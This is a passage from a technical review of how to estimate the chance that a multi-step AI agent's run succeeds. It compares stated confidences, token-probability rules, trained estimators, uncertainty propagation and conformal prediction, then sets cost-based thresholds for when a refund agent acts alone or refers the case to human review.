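| Mean of turns | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
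| Minimum | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Last turn | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| One judgement of the run | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The mean was the best of the four rules on function calling and the worst on airline tasks, where failed runs tended to have higher means. Results for individual models varied more. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, multiplying the token probabilities within each turn and averaging over turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23.

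Of the 240 combinations, 91 ranked runs worse than chance. Many of these results could be noise, since the typical 95% interval extended 0.10 either way, or 0.17 where one outcome was rare. But in 21 combinations the whole interval was below 0.5, compared with about six expected if the scores had been pure noise. Fifteen of the 21 were on telecom tasks, so a developer can't assume that higher token probabilities mean a better chance of success, even when the agent does the same general kind of work.

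Bouchard and Chauhan don't establish why some rankings were reversed. One possible reason is that the words of a routine action are easy for a model to predict, even when the action is a lookup that has already failed several times.

A rule can have a fairly low ECE and still rank runs in the wrong order. Across 20 pairings of model and task set, the mean of the per-token scores had its lowest ECE, 0.15, for Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, but its AUROC there was 0.34. About 80% of those runs succeeded and the scores were generally high, so the scores roughly matched the success rate even though failed runs tended to score higher than successful ones.

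More elaborate weighting didn't help. Bouchard and Chauhan tried several schemes that gave some turns more weight, for example when the conversation had drifted from the original request. On the airline, telecom and retail tasks, the best of these averaged an AUROC of 0.43, compared with 0.53 for the best simple rule.

Counting turns worked better than either. Shorter runs were more likely to succeed, and ranking runs by length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.66 on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues similarly found that stated confidences didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Bouchard and Chauhan didn't test a product across turns. It would have fallen as runs got longer, so it might have ranked runs well simply by measuring their length.

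King and colleagues tried the same four rules on per-token probabilities from their second model, with no more success. The AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 across their three main sets of tasks. The minimum had the lowest ECE of the four rules on EnterpriseOps-Gym (0.13) but the highest on SWE-Bench Verified (0.34).

### The last stated confidence

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to state a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The agents answered difficult research questions in English and Chinese by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. Five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters made eight attempts at each of 646 questions from three collections.

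The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 pairings of model and collection. Averaging the last three steps gave 0.80, the last five 0.78 and the whole run 0.71. Using the highest or lowest confidence in the run didn't beat the last step on average. The last step was best in 13 of the 15 pairings, and both exceptions were on the same collection of expert-level questions. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study of simulated household tasks, where the last confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 and the average confidence 0.783.

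This is roughly what one would expect if the last report uses the whole history, because earlier reports would then add little. But in attempts of at least 11 steps, the last report averaged 65%, although only 31% of those attempts succeeded. Its ECE was 0.34, despite its good ranking. The shop would have to recalibrate it before using it as a trust estimate.

Halfway through a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.60. Using the running minimum raised this to 0.62, the best result among the six ways of aggregating over time. Even 90% of the way through, no signal tested reached 0.70. Classifiers that combined stated confidence with four measures based on token probabilities did no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

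In their main prompt, Li and colleagues asked how likely the next action was to retrieve relevant information, which could explain why early answers predicted the final outcome poorly. To check, they tried two other prompts with one of the models, both asking for the chance that the current path would lead to the correct answer. Predictions were again weak early on and improved sharply near the end.

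### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early predictions to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70%. It then tried the Nobel Prize clue, and its confidence had fallen to 55% by the time it combined the two clues. The combined search led to the right person, Francis L. Bartels, and the agent's confidence rose to 95%. Its early confidences were for searches that had no bearing on the final answer.

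To measure how often agents switch approach, they searched the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, the English-language collection of web-search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. These figures are probably too low, because the search found only 76% of the switches that people identified when they labelled 200 of the runs by hand. Nearly everything the search flagged was a real switch.

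Confidence became more informative after the last switch. In the five steps before it, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 for every combination of model and collection. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5.

Hard questions could have produced this pattern by causing both more switching and worse forecasts. Li and colleagues therefore grouped one model's BrowseComp questions by how often it answered them correctly.

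| Questions | Runs with a switch | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 95.0% | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| Medium | 86.4% | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| Easy | 64.1% | 0.567 | 0.766 |

The improvement appears in all three groups, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But the steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has read more, and that might improve forecasts even if the agent never changed direction. A fairer test would compare steps at the same distance from the end in runs with and without a recent switch.

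Programming tasks offer some further support. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at a command line and their actions change files, half of the runs contained a switch, and the average was 2.1 switches. Halfway through, the stated confidence of the three models tested had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that early mistakes matter more when an agent can't drop them and search again.

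The early part of a research run contained some warning signs. Li and colleagues had a second model watch one agent's BrowseComp runs for behaviour such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the second model's assessment had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

### Why the best rule differed

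The three experiments seem to disagree about the last step, which was the best choice for stated confidences but close to useless for token probabilities. Li and colleagues recorded both kinds of number for the same runs, and the kind of number made a large difference even with the rule held fixed. One of their measures, perplexity, is the inverse of the per-token geometric mean, so it is closely related to the score in Bouchard and Chauhan's table. At the last step, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.67 and ranged from 0.48 to 0.85 across the 15 pairings, while stated confidence never fell below 0.74.

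The timing of the confidence scores explains why averaging harmed the ranking much more in one experiment than in the other. King and colleagues scored all their claims after the run, so no claim was out of date, and a mean could still rank runs about as well as any other rule. A mean over the steps of a research run, however, includes confidence in searches the agent has since abandoned. Multiplying would give an even worse trust estimate. BrowseComp runs averaged about 32 steps, and a confidence of 0.77 at each of 32 steps multiplies to 0.0002.

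No one has compared the product of an agent's stated per-stage confidences with its own last reported confidence on the same runs. The closest evidence is the direct forecast in the study by King and colleagues, for which Qwen read the whole run and gave one number.

| Tasks | Direct forecast ECE | Product ECE | Direct forecast AUROC | Product AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
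| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The product was much better calibrated on all three sets of tasks, including SkillsBench, whose long tasks come with written instructions for the agent. Its ranking was clearly worse on one set and about equal on the other two. A team with enough past outcomes to recalibrate a single forecast would therefore have much less reason to multiply claims, but switching to the single forecast would remove the list of claims that a reviewer can inspect.

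The AUROC of 0.85 for the last stated confidence is probably higher than a refund agent would achieve. An agent that finds nothing in a web search can often tell that it has failed, but a refund agent that has picked the wrong order may see nothing unusual in the record. On the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, which are the closest to the shop's work, the models' single judgements of their own runs had an average AUROC of 0.65. On the airline tasks, where an agent must also follow a company's rules about changes and refunds, the average was 0.44.

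## Can an estimator trained on whole runs replace a fixed rule?

A developer who knows how a few hundred past runs ended can train an estimator to predict success from the whole record of a run. Such estimators have ranked runs better than simple averages of token probabilities did. However, the main experiments didn't compare them with a product of stage confidences, and the estimators' accuracy can fall sharply when the tasks change.

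### A logistic model of the whole run

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* proposes a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which reduces the probabilities of all the tokens an agent wrote to 48 numbers. Some measure how confidence changed between steps or varied within them. Others describe the first and last steps or the length of the run. A logistic regression gives each number a weight:

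ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

This extends Platt scaling from one input to 48. Training fits the constant b and the weights to past outcomes, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. One form of the penalty sets many weights to zero, and the version that used it usually did better.

The study used eight sets of tasks. A language model judged whether each run had succeeded, and on a sample it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. The table covers SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard expert questions).

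| Method | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | HLE ECE | HLE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last step's token probabilities | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

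HTC's low ECE on HLE is less impressive than it looks. Judging by the baselines' scores, only about 10% of those runs succeeded, so a forecast of 0.10 for every run would have had a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as HTC's. HTC's constant b can also bring a high estimate below one half, which temperature scaling can't do. The improvement on GPQA is more convincing because the ranking improved too.

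HTC doesn't need much data for a trained method. With 100 to 400 training runs on SimpleQA, it had a lower average error than five more flexible models, and its results varied much less. Still, 400 of the shop's refunds would include only about 60 failures, which isn't many for fitting 48 weights.

### Reading the model's internal states

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* tests HTC against a logistic regression on the average token probability, a fairer baseline because it can correct for any success rate. It also tests two methods that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. The action representation probe averages the activations at the end of each action, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. Latent trajectory dynamics uses 28 measurements of how the activations change during the run.

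Three open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters attempted 200 command-line tasks, 1,014 database tasks and 971 Python problems, and automatic checks decided which runs succeeded. These are averages over the nine pairings of model and task set, always on runs held out from training:

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, recalibrated | 0.55 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
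| HTC | 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| Latent trajectory dynamics | 0.70 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Action representation probe | 0.76 | 0.179 | 0.042 |

Assigning every run its pairing's success rate would have given an average Brier score of 0.223. The recalibrated token probability was therefore almost useless for predicting which runs would succeed, even though it had the lowest ECE. HTC and the probe both helped predict this.

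Each model attempted each task only once, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise hard tasks rather than mistakes. Recognising hard tasks would still help a shop decide which refunds to check. The larger obstacle is that a shop renting a commercial model usually can't read its activations. If the shop can read them, the probe adds less than 0.05 milliseconds of computation.

### Training the agent's own reports

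Hathidara trains the agent itself to give better confidences. After an attempt ends, each reported confidence c earns a reward that depends on the outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure):

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If an agent's true chance of success is p and it reports a confidence of c, its expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 0.60 chance of success earns 0.76 on average by reporting 0.60, but 0.67 by reporting 0.90.

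Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks for 120 rounds, each with six attempts at each of four tasks, or 2,880 runs in total. Four variants of the reward lowered the ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so a constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

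The ranking also improved. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of those steps, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent solved about a fifth of the tasks both before and after training.

The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, it did improve at comparing attempts, though only in the first few steps. A shop usually attempts each refund once, so recognising difficult refunds is the more useful skill. But the shop would need a realistic simulator, because it can't let an agent practise on thousands of real payments.

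### New tasks and new models

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* also reports how HTC performs on one set of tasks after being trained on another. HotpotQA requires combining several facts, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice exam questions. All figures are for the reduced version.

| Trained on | Used on | ECE | ECE if trained on the target | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the target |
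|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The estimator trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE, but its probabilities were far too high. A team with this problem could keep the ranking and recalibrate the probabilities with a modest number of new outcomes. On GPQA, the transferred estimator also ranked runs less well, which recalibration can't fix.

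An estimator trained on seven datasets together was better calibrated on GAIA, a collection of general-assistant tasks, than one trained on GAIA itself, with an ECE of 0.118 against 0.142. But the general estimator had a lower AUROC, 0.647 against 0.686, and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

Updating the model can harm a trained estimator more than changing the task does. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, Hathidara found that token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, initially predicted success better than stated confidence did. After training, the model was most certain on steps that led to failure. Low entropy then predicted success with an AUROC of 0.40 on TextWorld and 0.43 on a simulated shopping site, where chance is 0.5. An estimator such as HTC that was fitted to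 token probabilities before such an update could then rank runs in the wrong order.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

Other methods carry uncertainty forward from one stage to the next. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, measure the uncertainty of a decision by its entropy, which is zero if only one decision is possible and 1 bit if two are equally likely. For the decision yₜ at step t of task x, they use the identity

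H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | earlier decisions, x) + I(yₜ; earlier decisions | x)

The first term on the right is intrinsic uncertainty, which remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second term, the mutual information, is the uncertainty the step inherits from those decisions.

Suppose the refund agent is equally likely to open either of two orders, and always refunds 50 dollars for one and 80 for the other. Once an order is open, the amount is fixed, so the intrinsic uncertainty is zero. Before the run starts, the amount is equally likely to be 50 or 80 dollars, and all of that uncertainty comes from the choice of order.

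Duan and colleagues estimate the inherited part by sampling ten runs and ten possible decisions at each step of each run, which takes about 100 times as many decisions as a single run. On Linux operating system tasks, their score averaged an AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best simple average of step uncertainties. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC for each model by 0.04 to 0.07.

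The shop would have to do this sampling in a copy of its systems, or it might refund the customer ten times. The score is also not a probability, and it misses consistent mistakes, because if an agent opens the same wrong order every time, its actions have zero entropy.

SAUP, a 2024 method by Zhao and colleagues, instead weights each step according to whether the agent's reasoning has drifted from the task and whether that reasoning fits what the agent has observed. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations, learns the weights. Duan and colleagues object that this requires labelled runs from the same kind of task.

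### One update, step by step

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, derive a rule for systems in which several agents send each other messages. Let u be the chance that an agent makes a new mistake, rₚ the chance that an incoming message p is wrong, and αₚ the chance that the agent accepts p if it is wrong. The chance that the agent's own output is wrong is then

r = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − α₁r₁) × (1 − α₂r₂) × …

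with one factor for each incoming message. An output is correct only if the agent makes no new mistake and accepts no wrong message. The rule multiplies these chances because it assumes that the events are independent.

The refund agent's four stages form a simple chain, in which each stage receives only the previous stage's output. The local chances of error are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. Suppose each stage accepts half of the errors it receives:

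1. Reading the request has nothing to inherit, so r = 0.02.
2. The order lookup accepts a wrong request with probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. It is right with probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so r = 0.0595.
3. The amount stage accepts a wrong order with probability 0.5 × 0.0595 = 0.030. It is right with probability 0.90 × 0.970 = 0.873, so r = 0.127.
4. The payment stage accepts a wrong amount with probability 0.5 × 0.127 = 0.063. It is right with probability 0.60 × 0.937 = 0.562, so r = 0.438.

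The rule gives a higher trust estimate when later stages catch more of the earlier errors. The estimate is 0.503, the same as under the product rule, if they catch none, and 0.60, the payment stage's own confidence, if they catch all of them.

The fixed rule can count one error twice when messages share a source. Suppose the order is wrong 10% of the time, and one agent uses it to find the amount while another uses it to find the account. Neither agent adds errors, and the payment agent accepts both messages. The rule gives the payment a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% chance of being wrong, but the true chance is 10%, because the payment is wrong only when the order is.

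The acceptance chances are also hard to estimate. The rule needs the chance that an agent accepts a wrong message, but Liu and colleagues ask each agent how far it accepted a message. An agent would presumably reject any message it knew was wrong.

They tested teams of four agents on mathematics, medical and programming questions, with two ways of measuring each agent's local uncertainty. The main results cover three models and three arrangements of agents. Their rule had a higher AUROC than the last agent's local uncertainty alone in 52 of 54 comparisons. The average AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.66 for agents in a chain, from 0.61 to 0.66 for agents in a hierarchy, and from 0.64 to 0.68 for agents without a leader. These tests measured ranking rather than calibration, so the shop would still have to recalibrate r before using it as a probability.

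### Passing on the alternatives

A single confidence doesn't reveal what else might be true. If the order stage passes on "order A, 0.70", the payment stage can't switch to order B when new evidence favours it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, pass on a list of possible answers instead, each with a weight and a compressed piece of the model's internal state. A trained network then revises the weights as evidence arrives. In the simplest version,

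new weight ∝ old weight × exp(evidence score)

Suppose orders A and B start with weights of 0.70 and 0.30, and the item's name then matches B. If the network gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 2, multiplying each weight by e raised to its score gives 0.70 for A and 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22 for B. Dividing by their sum gives B a probability of 0.76. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, except that the network has learned how strongly to weigh the evidence.

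Shi and colleagues tested two models on four sets of questions, and LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, it reached 0.80 with one of the models, compared with 0.59 for SAUP and 0.56 for UProp. LProp also corrected some wrong answers, so the three scores don't cover the same answers. The method needs training on correct answers, access to internal states and a list of candidates that includes the right one. A refund agent could list possible orders fairly easily, but an agent writing software couldn't list every possible program.

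Mao's *Thesis Proposal* (2026) suggests a rule that needs no training. It mixes the current step's confidence with the previous step's, after multiplying the previous step's by the probability the agent had given to the kind of result its tool returned. This lowers confidence after a surprise, even a good one. If the agent gave a search only a 0.30 chance of working and it worked, the rule would cut the confidence carried over from the previous step by 70%. Mao had planned tests on agents but not yet run them.

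### Conformal prediction for pipelines

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) instead uses conformal prediction. Each stage returns a set of possible outputs, such as "order A or order B", rather than a probability. Each possible output has a score that is higher the worse it fits, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it, and a stage's set contains every output with a score up to some threshold. *PASC* chooses one threshold for the whole pipeline so that, with a specified probability, every stage's set contains the right output.

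To find the threshold, the developer takes past runs for which the right output of every stage is known, scores those outputs, and keeps the largest score from each run. Every stage's set contains that stage's right output exactly when the run's largest score is at or below the threshold. With n past runs and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these largest scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 1,000 runs and a miss rate of 10%, it is the 901st smallest.

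The proof assumes that the 1,000 past runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new run's largest score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 runs' largest scores, so it has at least a 901/1,001 chance, just over 90%, of being within the threshold. The stages' errors can be correlated in any way, because each run contributes only one number.

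The guarantee fails if future runs differ systematically from past ones. A new model or a new kind of fraud could make high scores more common. So could calibrating on an unrepresentative sample, such as only the refunds that customers didn't complain about.

Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over runs, not a 90% chance of success for a particular refund. It could hold if the sets always contained the right outputs for easy refunds and often missed them for hard ones. A run can also fail when every set contains the right output. If the order stage's set contains A and B, and A is right, the set counts as correct even if the agent uses B.

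Kotte tested PASC on a pipeline that finds names in text, links each to a database entry and assigns it a type. With 1,000 calibration texts and a target of 90%, PASC's reported coverage was 96.4%. Setting a separate 90% threshold at each stage gave 86.5%. Dividing the permitted misses equally among the stages, which is also valid for any correlation between them, gave 93.4%. On the 20% of texts that were hardest for the first stage, PASC's coverage fell to 82%.

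Coverage was 76.6%, below the 80% target. This may be chance, but the calibration and test texts may also have differed. For the first stage alone, a threshold meant to cover 90% of texts covered 86% of the test texts, and about 90% after Kotte mixed the two groups at random.

A more basic problem is that the formulas Kotte gives for the experiment score the output the model preferred, while the theorem requires the score of the right output. "Coverage" is then the share of texts on which the model was confident enough at every stage, whether or not it was right. The theorem still stands, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often the sets contain the right outputs.

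A shop could use the theorem if it knew the correct order, amount and account for a sample of past refunds. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* describes a related method for working out how much of the uncertainty in a two-stage prediction comes from each stage.

### Labels, updates and audits

The methods differ mainly in what the developer must collect or have access to.

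| Method | Access needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| HTC | Token probabilities | Run outcomes |
| Action representation probe | Internal activations | Run outcomes |
| Hathidara's training | The model's weights and a simulator | Outcomes of many practice runs |
| UProp | Token probabilities and repeated runs | None |
| PropUQ-MAS | Local uncertainties and reported acceptance | None |
| LProp | Internal states and candidate answers | Correct answers |
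| PASC | Scores for possible outputs | The right output at every stage |

A fixed rule can compute an estimate without labels, but some are needed to show that the estimate is calibrated. HTC needs more labels because it fits up to 48 weights, while recalibrating a fixed rule's estimate involves only one number. A shop that already records whether each refund went well may find the difference small. PASC takes more labeling work because someone has to establish the right output at every stage, which is practical for refunds but often impossible for open-ended tasks.

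Changing the model changes the confidences that a fixed rule combines, so the rule needs rechecking too. A trained estimator has more ways to fail because each weight depends on a relationship that the update may have changed. The shop would have to test it on fresh outcomes after every significant update and perhaps refit it.

The fixed rule is easier to audit, because a reviewer can often trace a low product to one stage. A reviewer can also inspect HTC's weights, which show that the first and last steps often matter most. But knowing that token probabilities varied unusually at the last step doesn't help a reviewer find the wrong order, and the probe's 64 numbers have no plain meaning.

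A smaller trained model would avoid some of these problems. The shop could fit a logistic regression to the log-odds of the refund agent's four stage confidences, with only four weights and a constant. If the constant is zero and the weights sum to 1, the model is the logarithmic pool, and if all of that weight is on the last stage, it returns the last stage's reported confidence. The shop could then use past outcomes to choose between those rules or find a better mixture, and a reviewer could still see how much each stage contributed.

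## How should the estimate decide what the agent may do alone?

The agent should act alone when acting is worth more on average than handing the refund to a person. Suppose a correct refund gains the shop 1, a wrong one loses it 4, and a referral is worth 0. If the refund has a probability p of success, acting is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive when p is above 0.8. With a gain of G, a loss of L and a referral worth V, the agent should act when

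p > (L + V) / (G + L)

The threshold depends on the costs, not the model, an idea that Lin and colleagues trace to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. If acting alone saves 5 dollars of staff time and a wrong refund costs 20, the threshold is 0.8. If a wrong refund costs 200, it is 0.976, so the shop needs a higher threshold for expensive orders. The threshold also depends on the value of referring a case to a human. With the 5-dollar saving and 20-dollar loss, it rises to 0.90 if a referral is worth 2.50 dollars because reviewers usually get the refund right. It falls to 0.70 if a referral loses 2.50 dollars because customers have to wait a week.

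At a threshold of 0.8, the rules give different decisions for the example refund:

| Estimate | Decision | Average value of acting if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, 0.914 | Act | 0.57 |
| Linear pool, 0.858 | Act | 0.29 |
| Payment confidence alone, 0.60 | Refer | −1.00 |
| Product, 0.503 | Refer | −1.49 |

If the product is right, a shop that follows either pool loses about 1.5 per refund on average. If the logarithmic pool is right, a shop that follows the product gives up only 0.57. A shop that is unsure which of these two estimates is right should act only if it is more than 72% sure of the logarithmic pool, because the weighted average of the two exceeds 0.8 only above that level.

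The shop should refer this refund whether the confidences are local or run-level, because the payment confidence of 0.60 is the upper limit in the first case and the best estimate in the second.

### Calibration near the threshold

A trust estimate affects the decision only by falling above or below the threshold. Large errors elsewhere may therefore cost nothing, while small errors near 0.8 can be expensive. Suppose the shop tries two scores on 1,000 refunds:

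| Refunds | True success rate | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Score B has a much lower ECE than Score A (0.024 versus 0.11), but using it reduces the agent's total gain from 525 to 425. The agent acts on the 700 safe refunds with either score, but with Score B it also acts on the 200 doubtful ones, which lose 0.5 each on average.

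The shop should therefore check how often refunds with estimates between about 0.7 and 0.9 succeed. With 100 past refunds in that range, the standard error of the success rate is about 0.04, so the shop could detect a large error in the estimates but not a small one.

### Reviewing a fixed share of runs

Some shops can't choose a threshold because they have only enough staff to review, say, 20 refunds in every 100. They need the estimate only to rank refunds well by risk. In the earlier example of 100 refunds, 80 had a 0.95 chance of success and 20 had a 0.45 chance. With no review, the shop gains 85 from the successes and loses 60 on the failures, for a net gain of 25. Reviewing the 20 riskiest refunds raises the net gain to 60, while reviewing 20 at random lowers it from 25 to an average of 20.

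Halving every score would leave the same 20 refunds at the bottom, so the shop would still gain 60 by referring them. But if it kept the 0.8 threshold, it would refer all 100 refunds and gain nothing. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a strictly increasing recalibration doesn't change the ways a freely chosen threshold can divide the runs.

Ranking by probability works only if the refunds have similar stakes. If an error costs the full amount, a 500-dollar refund with a 0.90 chance of success has an expected loss of 50 dollars, and a 20-dollar refund with a 0.60 chance has an expected loss of 8 dollars. Ranking by probability would still put the 20-dollar refund first in the review queue. To rank by expected loss instead, the shop again needs calibrated probabilities.

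### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Researchers who compare estimators often don't know the operator's threshold. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging the value of accept-or-abstain decisions over every threshold t from 0 to 1. Accepting a success earns 1, accepting a failure loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. At t = 0.8 the loss is 4, as in the refund example.

An operator with threshold t accepts a run when its confidence c is at least t. Averaging over all thresholds means integrating the payoffs from 0 to c, since the operator abstains at higher thresholds and earns nothing there. The result is the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) for one run:

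- c if the run succeeded
- c + ln(1 − c) if it failed

Higher scores are better, and an operator who never accepts anything scores 0. A failed run scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.50 and −3.6 at 0.99. A failed run with a confidence of exactly 1 would score minus infinity, so researchers cap the confidence at 0.9999, which limits the lowest score to −8.21.

If a run's true chance of success is p, its expected score is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). The slope with respect to c is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero when c equals p, so the expected score is highest when the reported confidence matches the true chance of success.

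King and colleagues reported BAS for the rules they applied to the same claims and confidences:

| Rule | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SWE-Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | −0.43 | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean of all claims | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean, one level at a time | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| Maximum | −1.10 | −0.10 |
| Minimum (upper Fréchet bound) | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.06 | 0.29 |
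| Fitted model | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.29 |

On EnterpriseOps-Gym, an operator would have done better on average to refer every run than to trust the maximum, the minimum, or either kind of mean. The product was the best rule there and close to the best on SWE-Smith.

But these are low standards, because forecasting each benchmark's overall success rate for every run would have scored about 0.09 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and 0.34 on SWE-Smith, slightly better than any rule in the table. King and colleagues designed their method for operators with no past outcomes, who wouldn't know these rates. An operator who does know them gains little from the product by this measure.

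As with ECE, recalibration removed most of the product's lead over Qwen's direct forecast. In the larger EnterpriseOps-Gym test, temperature scaling raised the direct forecast's BAS from −0.57 to 0.07 and the product's from 0.08 to 0.10.

The best estimator can depend on how the operator uses it. On 304 programming runs by Claude Code, the product led to better decisions when averaged over thresholds, with a BAS of 0.34 against 0.25 for the direct forecast. But the direct forecast ranked the runs better, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.54, so an operator who could review only a fixed share of them would probably have preferred it.

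A few very confident mistakes can dominate BAS. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 and a mid-sized Mistral model had nearly the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69) and ranking quality on SimpleQA's factual questions, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

This penalty is partly irrelevant to the refund shop because, at its threshold of 0.8, a wrong refund costs 4 whether the estimate was 0.90 or 0.9999. Wu and colleagues let the operator give some thresholds more weight. A shop that knows its costs can go further and use past refunds to calculate the average gain at its own threshold.

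### When two runs have the same risk

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate gives only the chance of failure if the agent continues. The shop also needs to know what stepping in would achieve. Lin and colleagues, following Zhang and colleagues, define the intervention advantage as

expected value if someone steps in − expected value if the agent continues

Stepping in is worthwhile when this is positive, provided the values include the cost of doing so. Suppose three refunds each have a 0.70 chance of success:

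| Situation | Continue | Step in | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment, and the bank can recall a wrong payment, so an error loses only 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Before payment, and nobody can recall the money, so an error loses 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After an irrecoverable payment, with a review that costs 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The shop should step in only for the second refund. It can let the agent try the first, and it is too late to help with the third.

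Zhang and colleagues measured how much this distinction matters by replaying agents' attempts at ALFWorld's household tasks. From the same point in an attempt, they tried continuing, handing over to an idealised expert, and quitting. They scored each policy by its regret, the value it lost compared with the best of the three options.

A model trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513. The same type of model, given the same inputs but trained to predict the value of handing over, had a regret of 0.094. When the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting 48%. No threshold on the risk score could separate these cases well. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions that used the scaled confidence still had a regret of 0.318.

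In a further test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller that had learned from the results of handing over did so in 35% of the tasks and succeeded in 45%. A controller that reacted to predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. Some of the gain may have come from quitting at better moments rather than from better handovers, since the experiment didn't separate the two effects. The gains were small on mathematics and multi-step factual questions, where the only help available was for the same model to check its own answer.

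An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Even in the best case, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on multi-step factual questions from 64% to 38.5%.

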